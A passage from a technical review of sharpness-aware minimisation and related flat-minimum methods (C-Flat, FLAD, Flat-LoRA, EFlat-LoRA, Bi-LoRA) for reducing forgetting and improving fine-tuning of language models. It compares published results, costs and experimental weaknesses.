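| | Ordinary training on digits | SAM on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp start | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Flat start | 4.3 | 2.0 |

A flat start and SAM on the digits each reduced forgetting, and combining them reduced it most, although results varied between task orders by about as much as the averages. Learning accuracy was above 99% in every condition, so better learning can't explain the differences in forgetting.

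The experiment shows that a flat start can lead to flatter minima on later tasks. However, it measured forgetting of the digits and not of the house numbers. It therefore does not test whether pretraining with SAM protects what the network learned in pretraining, which a language-model developer would want to know.

### Adding flatness to replay and projection

SAM changes how each update is computed, so researchers can combine it with other remedies for forgetting, most simply with replay. Deng and colleagues added a SAM-like step to replay, computing it on new and stored data together, and raised final accuracy on ten shuffled-digit tasks from 86.2% to 90.4%. When Mehta and colleagues added SAM to replay, forgetting on their five image datasets fell from 35.0 to 27.3 points in a randomly initialised network. On a sequence of text tasks with pretrained DistilBERT, forgetting rose slightly,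 from 7.3 to 7.8 points.

The main method in Deng and colleagues' study, FS-DGPM, builds on gradient projection memory (GPM). GPM blocks all movement along its stored directions, whereas FS-DGPM gives each direction an importance between 0 and 1.

1. Move the weights uphill on the new batch's loss, but only within the stored directions.
2. At that point, compute the gradient on the new batch and some old examples together.
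3. Lower a direction's importance if the new and old data pull the same way along it, and raise it if they pull in opposite ways.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the gradient, removing each stored component in proportion to its importance.

FS-DGPM had both higher final accuracy and more forgetting than GPM on all four benchmarks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, here split into 40 tasks, final accuracy was 67.4% with GPM and 70.4% with FS-DGPM. Better learning added about 6.5 points, and extra forgetting took away about 3.5.

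Some of this comes from loosening the projection, which lets the network learn more and forget more. But the flatness step by itself had a similar effect. On CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 related sets of classes, adding the flatness step to the loosened projection raised final accuracy from 56.8% to 58.8% and forgetting from 2.4 to 3.0 points. Forgetting was only 0.4 points with GPM alone on this benchmark, so a flatter minimum could prevent almost none.

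### C-Flat

Bian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, argued that SAM's objective can prefer the wrong minimum. SAM minimises the highest loss within the radius, so a sharp minimum with a very low loss at its centre can beat a flatter one with a slightly higher loss. Their method, C-Flat, adds a penalty on the steepest slope in the neighbourhood:

max L(θ + ε) + cρ × max |∇L(θ + ε)|

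Each maximum is over all ε with norm at most ρ, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the gradient of the second term requires products with the Hessian, so a step takes two forward and four backward passes, compared with two of each for SAM.

The team added C-Flat to seven continual-learning methods in six class-incremental settings. Anytime accuracy rose in 39 of the 42 comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The average gain was about 0.9 points. They used a single ordering of the classes and gave no error bars, but so many small gains in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. C-Flat also produced flatter minima. With one method on CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue late in training was 6.3 with C-Flat and 21.1 without it.

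For three of the methods, Bian and colleagues reported accuracy on old and new classes separately.

| Method | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 36.4 → 37.1 | 80.3 → 82.2 |
| PODNet | 46.3 → 47.4 | 62.7 → 64.8 |
| FOSTER | 58.5 → 61.4 | 62.1 → 63.1 |

With iCaRL and PODNet, new classes gained more than old ones. The old classes were once new, so C-Flat may have improved how well the network first learned them rather than how well it retained them. Only FOSTER shows the pattern expected from less forgetting.

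Using C-Flat in only half of the iterations kept most of the gain for most methods and took roughly 60–70% of the time. A successor, *C-Flat++* (2025), reports similar accuracy to C-Flat with much less training time.

### Keeping only the noise in the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM helps when it moves uphill on a small batch's loss but barely helps when it moves uphill on the whole training set's loss. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sharpness*, based a method called FLAD on this difference. They split a batch's gradient into two parts: one along the full-data gradient, which all batches roughly share, and a remainder specific to that batch, which they call noise. FLAD uses only the noise to choose the uphill direction.

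Computing the full-data gradient at every step would take far too long, so FLAD keeps a running average m of recent batch gradients and subtracts a fixed multiple of it:

ε = ρ(g − σm) / |g − σm|

Suppose the batch gradient g is (1, 0.5), m is (1, 0), σ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.2. SAM moves the weights by (0.179, 0.089), mostly in the shared direction. FLAD moves them by (0.039, 0.196), mostly in the direction specific to this batch. FLAD then computes the gradient at the new point and applies it in full, so it removes the shared part only from the temporary move, not from the update. It treats the uphill move in C-Flat's second term the same way.

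To check which part matters, Chen and colleagues tried several uphill directions for the second term alone, in ordinary image classification. The noise direction gave the best accuracy, and the full-gradient direction lowered it. They argue that penalising the shared direction works against the progress of training.

They then compared the optimisers in class-incremental tests, using six continual-learning methods on four benchmarks drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The table below shows the gains in anytime accuracy over ordinary training, averaged over the 24 combinations of method and benchmark. The last column leaves out one combination because all three optimisers gained between 8 and 10 points on it.

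| Optimiser | Forward and backward passes per step | Average gain | Average gain without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 2 and 2 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| C-Flat | 2 and 4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| FLAD | 2 and 4 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

FLAD came first in all 24 combinations, about 0.7 points ahead of both SAM and C-Flat on average. Its lead in final accuracy was about 1.0 point over SAM and 0.8 over C-Flat. Many of the individual leads are smaller than the spread over three runs, but the consistency suggests a real, modest improvement. C-Flat did no better than SAM here despite its extra backward passes. (The average gains over C-Flat that the paper prints, from 0.97% to 2.18%, are a third too high, because they match the sum of four relative gains divided by three.)

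The comparison with ordinary training is less well controlled, because the ordinary runs used stronger weight decay and 200 passes through the data instead of 170. To reduce computation, Chen and colleagues also tried using FLAD for only part of each task. Using it in 30% of the passes cut the added computation by at least half, and using it in 10–20% gave a clear gain over ordinary training. They did not measure forgetting separately, so FLAD's lead could come entirely from better learning.

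### How these tests differ from fine-tuning a language model

All of these studies use the flatness method from the first task onwards, as the Taylor argument requires. The equivalent for a language model would be to use SAM in pretraining, so the results are much weaker evidence about the effect of using it only in fine-tuning.

Using SAM on every task also combines two effects: it flattens the loss on earlier tasks and changes how the weights move while learning later ones. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to use SAM on only some tasks, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with their stable regime.

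The boundaries between tasks in these experiments are unusually clear. A network typically makes many passes over one small set of classes, gets close to a minimum, and then moves on to different classes. The curvature argument fits these conditions well. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of overlapping subjects, often in a single pass. The image experiments also mostly use plain gradient descent with momentum, whereas language model training uses AdamW.

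Results from small models are hard to extrapolate, even within one study. In Mehta and colleagues' ordinary training runs on five text datasets, models with 66 million, 110 million and 336 million parameters forgot 16.7, 13.6 and 10.2 points respectively. On 15 text datasets, the same models forgot 18.8, 19.2 and 23.4 points. The largest model forgot the most in this case, but it had also learned the tasks best, so it had more performance to lose.

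## Fine-tuning trials: task accuracy, LoRA and cost

Most trials of SAM on pretrained language models have measured how well the model learns its new task, not what it forgets. Developers need these results too, because SAM's extra computation is easier to accept if the model also gets better at the new task.

### The first trials, on T5

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, reported what they believed to be the first gains from SAM on language tasks. They fine-tuned all the weights of T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. The tests included GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, and Natural Questions, a set of questions the model had to answer from memory. Each cell below gives the score without SAM, then with it.

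| Model | SuperGLUE | SuperGLUE, 5% of the training data | GLUE | Natural Questions, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (77 million parameters) | 67.7 → 68.4 | 50.2 → 51.9 | 79.8 → 79.9 | 12.4 → 13.1 |
| Base (250 million) | 75.3 → 78.5 | 52.9 → 56.7 | 84.7 → 85.1 | 18.1 → 20.6 |
| Large (800 million) | 84.3 → 84.6 | 62.8 → 64.3 | 86.2 → 88.3 | 22.3 → 25.0 |
| XL (3 billion) | 87.2 → 89.1 | 75.9 → 77.0 | 89.9 → 90.2 | 27.5 → 28.8 |

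SAM raised every score in the table. Bahri and colleagues found no clear pattern in the gains by model size, though they had expected smaller gains in larger models. On a multilingual version of T5, the average gains were all under one point.

SAM's gain on SuperGLUE was larger with scarce data for three of the four model sizes. On Natural Questions, the gain was larger with scarce data mostly in relative terms. Base gained 0.8 points with 5% of the data, which is 17% of a very low score, and 2.5 points, or 14%, with all the data. On TriviaQA, SAM made the XL model slightly worse with 5% of the data.

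Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once and kept the best checkpoint separately for each task, so every score includes some luck. Some of the tasks are also tiny. COPA, one of the eight in SuperGLUE, has 100 test questions, and seven more right answers on it account for 0.9 points of Base's 3.2-point gain. Three hyperparameter sweeps in the appendix include the same default settings, which gives a check on the noise. The overall SuperGLUE scores at those settings were 78.5, 78.5 and 78.6, even though COPA scores ranged from 73 to 78. Every radius they tried from 0.02 to 0.4 also beat ordinary training. The gain for Base on SuperGLUE is therefore probably real, but differences of 0.1 to 0.3 elsewhere in the table could easily be chance.

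To save compute, they used only a quarter of each batch to find the uphill direction, which made training about 25% slower instead of 100%. Using the whole batch gave 78.8 on SuperGLUE, so using a quarter lowered the score only slightly. Splitting the uphill batch into smaller groups, each with its own perturbation, did not help, although it had in the image experiments.

### What SAM perturbs in a LoRA adapter

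Bahri and colleagues trained every weight. With LoRA, only the adapter's matrices B and A train, so the obvious approach is to run SAM on those. If SAM moves them by ε_B and ε_A, the full weights change by

(B + ε_B)(A + ε_A) − BA = Bε_A + ε_B A + ε_B ε_A

The columns of Bε_A are combinations of B's columns, and the rows of ε_B A are combinations of A's rows. The last term, ε_B ε_A, is negligible. Liu and colleagues found it more than 10,000 times smaller than the other two in the experiments for their method, Bi-LoRA. SAM on the adapter therefore searches for higher loss only within a small subspace defined by B and A.

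At the start of training the subspace is even smaller. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. By the chain rule, and leaving out LoRA's scale factor, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. B starts at zero, so A's gradient is zero and SAM's first uphill step perturbs only B. This changes the full weights by a multiple of GAᵀA, which depends only on the part of G in the span of A's rows. If the matrix has 4,096 columns and the rank is 8, A's random rows span 8 of 4,096 dimensions and capture on average about 0.2% of G's squared length.

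A solution can then be flat in the adapter's weights and sharp in the full ones. As an example, take a layer with one row and two weights, and let fine-tuning change them by w₁ and w₂. B is a single number b, and A is (a₁, a₂), so w₁ = ba₁ and w₂ = ba₂. Suppose the loss is

L = ½(w₁ − 0.1)² + 50w₂²

and training ends at b = 0.1, A = (1, 0), where the loss is zero. In the full weights, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and 100. In the adapter's three weights they are 1.01, 1 and 0. Raising a₂ by 0.1 moves w₂ by only 0.01 and adds 0.005 to the loss, while raising w₂ itself by 0.1 adds 0.5.

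Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in T5-base. They fine-tuned it on CoLA, a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, then moved the weights a fixed distance in a direction that increases the loss and tested it again.

| Training | No move | Uphill in the adapter's weights | Uphill in the full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.6 | 42.1 | 19.1 |
| SAM on the adapter | 61.0 | 52.1 | 24.8 |
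| Bi-LoRA | 61.1 | 48.5 | 32.9 |

SAM on the adapter gave the best protection against moves in the adapter's weights, but Bi-LoRA did better in the full weights.

The usual argument for caring about the full weights is that developers merge BA into the pretrained matrix W₀ before using the model. Merging changes the model's answers only through rounding, so this is a weak reason to expect higher test accuracy. It is a better reason to expect less forgetting, because later training can move the merged weights in directions the old adapter could not reach.

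### Flat-LoRA: random noise on the full weights

Applying SAM to the full weight space would require a second gradient and a copy of every weight. *Flat-LoRA* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by perturbing the weights randomly instead of searching for the worst nearby point.

1. Add the adapter to the pretrained matrix to get W₀ + BA.
2. Add random noise to every entry. The noise in each row is about σ times as long as the row, with σ rising to 0.05 over the course of training on language tasks.
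3. Compute the gradients for A and B at the noisy weights.
4. Remove the noise, then update A and B with those gradients.

A random number generator produces the same noise whenever it starts from the same seed, so the program stores only the seed and the length of each row, and rebuilds the noise when it has to subtract it.

Over many steps, training with Flat-LoRA's random weight noise lowers the average loss around the merged weights, whereas SAM lowers the highest loss nearby. To second order, noise with variance v in every weight adds ½v times the trace of the Hessian to the average loss. Flat-LoRA's noise varies with the norm of each weight row, so it penalises a weighted trace. Random perturbations had barely helped in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's image experiments, so it was not obvious that this approach would work.

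On five GLUE tasks with T5-base, over three runs, the average score rose from 88.99 to 89.47 at rank 8 and from 89.15 to 89.72 at rank 16. Most of the gain came from the two smallest datasets, with practically none on the largest. The gains were larger on Llama 2-7B, where accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 57.5 ± 0.5 to 60.7 ± 0.6. Plain LoRA took 7 hours 22 minutes and used 23.49 gigabytes of memory, and the noise added 11 minutes and 0.12 gigabytes.

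Li and colleagues also compared perturbing the full weights with perturbing the adapter weights. With SAM, perturbing the full weights scored 0.36 points higher on CoLA and 0.28 higher on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.2 and 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the choice of weights to perturb affects accuracy. The best radius was 0.05 for the full weights but 0.003 for the adapter weights, so a developer who copies a radius from one to the other could easily conclude that SAM does nothing.

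### EFlat-LoRA: a full-space perturbation moved into B

*EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the uphill direction but calculates it differently. It estimates the full-weight gradient G from the gradients LoRA already provides. The gradient for B is GAᵀ, so multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse of Aᵀ (the closest thing to an inverse for a non-square matrix) recovers part of G. The gradient for A likewise gives a second estimate, and the method averages the two. It then scales the result to length ρ, as SAM would in the full weights, and multiplies it by the pseudo-inverse of A to turn it into a change to B alone.

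EFlat-LoRA avoids computing a second gradient by perturbing B with a running average of these changes from earlier steps. Each step computes one gradient at the perturbed point and uses it to update both the adapter and the average.

The perturbation starts in the full space, but its final effect on the full weights is ε_B A, whose rows are always combinations of A's rows. In the two-weight example, where A is (1, 0), the method would perturb w₁ but never w₂, the sharp direction. It does fix one defect of applying SAM to the adapter, the perturbation's dependence on the sizes of A and B. Any gain probably comes from that fix or from leaving A unperturbed, rather than from a wider search.

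On eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), EFlat-LoRA averaged 89.4, compared with 88.4 for LoRA and 88.9 for full fine-tuning. But Deng and colleagues took the LoRA and full fine-tuning scores from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. One task, CoLA, accounts for 0.4 of the one-point gain over LoRA, and its score has an error of ±1.2. When they ran LoRA themselves, on GPT-2, EFlat-LoRA beat it on BLEU (overlap with reference texts) by 0.5 for the medium model and 0.3 for the large one.

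The running average also lowers accuracy compared with computing both gradients. When RoBERTa had only a few training examples, LoRA averaged 80.0, EFlat-LoRA 82.3, and the version that computed both gradients 83.1. With Qwen-VL-Chat, which answers questions about images, the best of four radii beat LoRA by 1.5 points on one test, but the other three scored slightly below LoRA. The published version of the work, *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), renames the method EFMLoRA and reports the same headline gains.

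### Bi-LoRA: a second adapter that goes uphill

Bi-LoRA gives the perturbation an adapter of its own:

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

1. Compute one gradient at W, with both adapters in place.
2. Use it to move B₁ and A₁ downhill, as in ordinary LoRA.
3. Use the same gradient to move B₂ and A₂ uphill.
4. If the total length of B₂A₂ across all layers exceeds ρ, shrink it to ρ.

The developer discards the second adapter after training. SAM builds a new perturbation at every step, while Bi-LoRA keeps adjusting the same one, so part of its uphill direction is always out of date. The second adapter also has a low rank and covers a small subspace at any moment, but this subspace is separate from the one the task uses. On CoLA, the second adapter kept changing until the last fifth of training, long after the first had nearly stopped changing.

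Liu and colleagues tested whether Bi-LoRA's gain comes simply from the trainable weights its extra adapter adds. When they trained both adapters downhill on Llama 3.1-8B, the average over four tests was 49.86, against 49.79 for plain LoRA and 51.19 for Bi-LoRA, so the gain comes from moving the extra adapter uphill. Removing the limit on the length of the uphill movement lowered Bi-LoRA's average to 47.71.

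They also ran the broadest comparison of these methods. The first two score columns are for Llama 2-7B. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The last two columns show average scores on four tests after training on general instructions. The errors are standard errors over three runs.

| Method | Gradients per step | GSM8K | HumanEval | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
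| Plain LoRA | 1 | 58.2 ± 0.3 | 24.8 ± 0.2 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| SAM on the adapter | 2 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 26.6 ± 0.4 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Simple random noise on the full weights | 1 | 59.4 ± 0.6 | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Flat-LoRA | 1 | 59.4 ± 0.3 | 26.7 ± 0.2 | 50.6 | 66.0 |
| Bi-LoRA | 1 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 27.2 ± 0.4 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Applying SAM to the adapter seems a poor choice at equal compute, because it needs two gradients per step and simple random noise does about as well with one. Bi-LoRA's lead over plain LoRA on GSM8K is 2.1 points, more than four times the combined standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over Flat-LoRA is much less certain, because Li and colleagues reported 60.65 for Flat-LoRA on the same model and test, which is above Bi-LoRA's score here. No adapter method came near full fine-tuning's score of 33.1 on HumanEval. The gains were smaller on smaller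 models such as T5-base, which rose from 84.3 to 84.8 on GLUE.

### Time and memory

The extra memory SAM needs depends on which weights it perturbs. Full-weight SAM on a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes for a second copy of the weights at two bytes each, while SAM on an adapter needs a trivial amount. Liu and colleagues measured the overhead on Llama 3.1-8B.

| Method | Seconds per step | Memory (gigabytes) |
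|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.93 | 23.69 |
| SAM on the adapter | 19.23 | 24.00 |
| Bi-LoRA | 9.71 | 24.32 |

EFlat-LoRA adds training time in the same range as Bi-LoRA. On GPT-2, it took 12% longer than LoRA for the medium model and 18% longer for the large one. Its two-gradient version slightly more than doubled the time.

For training without adapters, *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by applying SAM's uphill move and the AdamW update to only some layers at each step. The method draws these layers at random, about a fifth of the total in most experiments, using a separate probability for each layer. It then raises the probability of layers that had large gradients. A lower limit on the probabilities gives every layer some chance of selection, which proved essential. When Cheng and colleagues always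 picked the layers with the largest gradients, more than two thirds of the layers received no update during the first pass over the data, and training failed.

| Test | AdamW | Full SAM | Sparse-layer SAM | Time saved against full SAM | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model on CIFAR-100 | 87.49 | 87.86 | 87.83 | 14% | 8% |
| RoBERTa on GLUE | 86.04 | 86.92 | 86.78 | 17–26% | 7–20% |
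| Llama 3.2-3B, eight tests | 59.04 | 59.29 | 59.36 | 21% | 8% |

Sparse-layer SAM's savings are modest. In the two language models, each of a step's two passes computes gradients for only 21–22% of the weights, so together they cover fewer weights than one ordinary AdamW step. But the program must still run the whole model forwards twice and carry the error signal back through layers it is not updating. On the image model, each pass through the data took 119 seconds with AdamW, 231 with full SAM and 198 with sparse-layer SAM. AdamW could therefore have made five passes in the time sparse-layer SAM took to make three, but all the methods ran for the same number, so the scores do not show which is better for a given amount of computing.

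Cheng and colleagues ran the image tests three times, with errors below 0.1 points, but gave no error bars for the language models. Without them, the 0.3-point spread across methods on Llama is weak evidence of a difference. None of their baselines combines the same layer sampling with plain AdamW, so part of any benefit could come from updating fewer weights at a time. They suggest that the Llama result reflects less forgetting, but they compare tuned models only with each other, so they cannot tell whether a model forgot less or learned the new task better.

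### How the gains compare with ordinary tuning

Across these trials, SAM and related methods usually add 0.3 to 2 points, and occasionally 3. Changes to ordinary settings can affect scores far more. Li and colleagues point out that their plain LoRA baseline scored 57.47 on GSM8K, while an earlier paper had reported 42.08 for LoRA on the same test. This 15-point difference is nearly five times the gain from Flat-LoRA.

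In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for LoRA variants in general. Of 64 papers on such variants, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants properly, on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The best scores were within 1–2% of each other. On maths with the smallest model, the ten methods' best scores, averaged over three runs, were within 0.84 points of each other, although their best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants. With suitable settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of them, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting.

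None of Lee and colleagues' nine variants uses SAM, so SAM's gains might survive the same treatment. This is worth checking because they found that variants with a larger top Hessian eigenvalue at the start of training generally needed a lower learning rate. A method that flattens the loss may therefore work best at a higher rate than plain LoRA, and a comparison at one shared rate could favour either. Liu and colleagues searched over several learning rates, but in the settings they list, all the adapter methods use the same rate within each experiment.

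The radius ρ also needs tuning. In Bi-LoRA's own tests on GSM8K, changing ρ between 0.01 and 0.2 moved the score from 58.8 to 60.7, almost as much as the method's advantage over LoRA. Tuning ρ for SAM while leaving LoRA at a single setting therefore gives SAM more chances to score well. A comparison at equal compute should tune plain LoRA too, because the time that SAM adds to one adapter run on Llama 3.1-8B is enough to train plain LoRA a second time at another learning rate.

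## Forgetting trials: SAM during instruction tuning

The best-known test of SAM against forgetting in language models is *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, which Li and colleagues (a different team from Flat-LoRA's) published in November 2024. They reported that SAM removed almost all the forgetting on two of three datasets. Cheng and colleagues say this finding inspired their test on Llama 3.2. But this early result comes from models released by early 2024, and the closest later tests on language models found much smaller effects.

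### The two-stage experiment

Li and colleagues trained base models with AdamW on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They then trained each model on a second dataset, with or without SAM. The second dataset was ShareGPT (about 52,000 conversations with ChatGPT), Open-Platypus (24,900 reasoning problems) or MetaMathQA (395,000 maths problems). They sorted their tests of general ability into four groups (academic knowledge, reading, reasoning and science exams) and averaged the group scores.

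| Model and second dataset | After Alpaca | AdamW, one pass | AdamW, two passes | SAM, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, ShareGPT | 51.92 | 45.39 | 45.84 | 51.55 |
| Llama2-7B, Open-Platypus | 51.92 | 45.05 | 45.22 | 52.23 |
| Llama2-7B, MetaMathQA | 51.92 | 45.65 | 45.12 | 48.91 |
| Llama2-13B, Open-Platypus | 61.54 | – | 52.21 | 61.99 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, Open-Platypus | 31.68 | – | 31.86 | 31.64 |

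The paper's main comparison gave AdamW two passes through the data and SAM one, because a SAM step takes twice the computation. AdamW therefore made twice as many updates, which could have caused more forgetting. The single-pass runs in the appendix rule this out for Llama2-7B, since AdamW forgot about as much in one pass as in two, and SAM still led by 3.3 to 7.2 points.

TinyLlama barely changed either way, but it had little to forget. After instruction tuning on Alpaca, it scored 23.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. The claim that SAM helps more as models grow therefore depends on the results from the two Llama2 models.

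On MetaMathQA, SAM prevented only about half of the forgetting, and the amount varied by benchmark. After one pass, Llama2-7B's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 66.4 to 47.8 with AdamW but only to 65.2 with SAM. Its MMLU score fell from 40.5 to 32.8 with AdamW and to 34.8 with SAM. One pass through MetaMathQA takes about 3,090 steps, compared with 195 for Open-Platypus. If SAM merely slows the model's departure from its old weights, a longer run should show more forgetting, as this one does. But the datasets also differ in content, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

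### Lost knowledge or changed answers

Some of the AdamW scores seem to reflect a change in how the model answers more than a loss of knowledge. After one pass through ShareGPT, Llama2-7B scored 25.0% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. On AX-g, a two-choice test about pronouns, it scored 50.00% in all six AdamW runs. The right answers are evenly split, so a model that always gives the same answer gets exactly 50%. Llama2-13B dropped from 80.4 to 50.4 on OpenBookQA, while its scores on RACE, a reading test, moved by less than two points.

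The second stage also involved very little training. The single pass through Open-Platypus used a learning rate of 0.000005, a quarter of the rate for Alpaca, and took about a sixth as many steps. AdamW could therefore move each weight only about a twenty-fifth as far as in the first stage, which is unlikely to erase much academic knowledge.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which small transformers were pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that left out some of its rules. Fine-tuning suppressed the old behaviour quickly, but the underlying ability deteriorated only after much longer training. SAM may likewise have preserved Llama2's answering habits more than its knowledge. That would still be useful to a developer, but a few worked examples in the prompt might achieve the same thing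 with far fewer resources. Retesting the AdamW models with such examples would show how much they had actually lost.

### Whether SAM learned the new data

After training on Open-Platypus, Li and colleagues used HellaSwag and TruthfulQA to check that SAM had not simply prevented learning. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

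| Llama2-7B | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| After Alpaca | 65.00 | 22.64 |
| After Open-Platypus, AdamW | 73.16 | 23.87 |
| After Open-Platypus, SAM | 73.49 | 23.99 |

Neither test measures success on reasoning problems like those in Open-Platypus. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the SAM model got one more right than the AdamW model and 11 more than the Alpaca model. HellaSwag also counts towards the average for general reasoning, so the same score is used as evidence of both learning and retention. The HellaSwag score rose to between 71.7 and 73.8 whichever dataset came second, including the maths problems, so the rise is weak evidence of any effect specific to Open-Platypus.

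The starting score of 65.00 may be a mistake, because the Alpaca model has the same score on COPA, the next column of the results. Its two RACE scores are also identical, at 55.22, though the two differ by about two to five points in every other Llama2-7B run. Correcting such errors would hardly change the overall averages, but it could remove most of the evidence that either model learned anything from Open-Platypus.

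On many of the other tests, the SAM model scored about the same as the Alpaca model it started from. Both scored 45.08 on the science exam and 65 on COPA, and their MMLU scores were 41.1 and 40.5. The scores could be similar because SAM fully prevented forgetting or because training hardly changed the model.

The large radius makes the second possibility more plausible. Li and colleagues recommend a ρ of 2, forty times the usual 0.05. The radius per weight in a model with 6.7 billion weights is then only about four times that of a model with 60 million weights and a ρ of 0.05. But the linear estimate of the rise in loss at the uphill point is ρ|g|, which is 2 if the gradient has length 1. That rise would make the correct tokens about seven times less likely on average. A gradient computed there may be a poor guide to learning the new data. It may also change sign more often from batch to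 batch, in which case AdamW's running average would cancel part of the movement.

SAM was applied only in the second stage, to the loss on the new data, so the Taylor argument gives no reason to expect it to protect against forgetting. The model trained with SAM may have forgotten less because it learned less, because its weights moved less, or because they moved in a less harmful direction. The paper reports none of the three measurements that would distinguish these explanations: the loss on unseen examples from the second dataset, the length of Δ, and the directional sharpness of the old loss along Δ. For MetaMathQA, accuracy on the GSM8K test set would be an obvious addition, since many MetaMathQA problems derive from GSM8K's training set.

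*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the change in old-task loss along the actual sequence of updates. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares the optimisers AdamW and Muon in RL on maths. Forgetting followed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model more closely than it followed the choice of optimiser.

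A fair comparison would also run AdamW at several learning rates and stop training at several points. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* warns that pursuing the last small gains on a new task can cause large losses in earlier abilities, and proposes choosing checkpoints by both new-task performance and retention.

### The link to flatness

Li and colleagues tried SAM because sharper models seemed to forget more. They measured the loss surface around three versions of Llama2-7B along two random directions. The last version was trained on Auto-Wiki, a set of sentences from Wikipedia, each paired with a simpler rewording.

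| Training | Average curvature | Mean of three sharpness measures | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52.87 | 74.59 | 40.53 |
| Alpaca, then Open-Platypus | 52.98 | 76.10 | 33.46 |
| Alpaca, then Auto-Wiki | 53.77 | 78.50 | 23.31 |

Three models would fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance. The differences in curvature are also tiny. Average curvature rose by 0.2% between the first two models, while MMLU fell by seven points.

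More importantly, the study took its measurements after the second stage. Both models that forgot started from the same Alpaca weights, so the curvature in the Taylor argument was the same for both and can't explain why one forgot more. None of the three models was trained with SAM, so the study doesn't show that SAM made Llama2 flatter.

### Weight averaging and rehearsal

Wise-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

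θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

With α = ½, the displacement is half as long, and the quadratic approximation predicts a quarter of the damage. Li and colleagues tried both this method and rehearsal, also called replay, on Llama2-7B with Open-Platypus. The average before the second stage was 51.92.

| Second stage | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| No other remedy | 45.22 | 52.23 |
| Rehearsal | 48.09 | 51.11 |
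| Wise-FT | 51.04 | 52.01 |

SAM improved the results of both other remedies, but adding either one to SAM slightly lowered the score, so the paper's description of SAM as complementary to them is only half true. SAM alone had already reached the Alpaca level, which left little to recover. Wise-FT alone recovered 5.8 of the 6.7 lost points without computing any extra gradients, which makes it a strong alternative to SAM.

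But averaging also removes some of what the model has just learned, which Li and colleagues did not measure. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports both forgetting and maths accuracy for models trained on MetaMathQA. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Gemma 2 2B's scores on three measures of general ability by 2.2, 4.0 and 11.6 points. Averaging with α = 0.5 removed the first two losses and cut the third to 2.8 points, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 63.4% to 53.3%. Averaging also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's maths accuracy, by 9.9 points.

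The trade-off was milder in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025). Full fine-tuning on MetaMathQA cut the general average of Llama 3-8B from 56.3 to 31.3, and Wise-FT brought it back to 45.8. Fine-tuning raised the maths score only from 79.2 to 81.8, so the model had little new skill to lose, and Wise-FT lowered the score to 80.8. Plain LoRA did better than Wise-FT, with a general average of 56.1 and a maths score of 80.9. Li and colleagues did not compare SAM with LoRA, which is the remedy many developers would already be using.

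### Later tests

Cheng and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment in their Llama 3.2-3B trial, which also used Open-Platypus as the second dataset. They started from the developer's instruction-tuned version and trained it for one pass. SAM beat AdamW by only 0.25 points. Nearly all of that lead came from RTE, a 277-question test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which the SAM model got five more questions right. The SAM model did slightly worse on MMLU's humanities questions.

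This is close to a null result, but it doesn't directly contradict the Llama2 findings. Cheng and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 rather than 2. AdamW may also have caused little forgetting for SAM to prevent.

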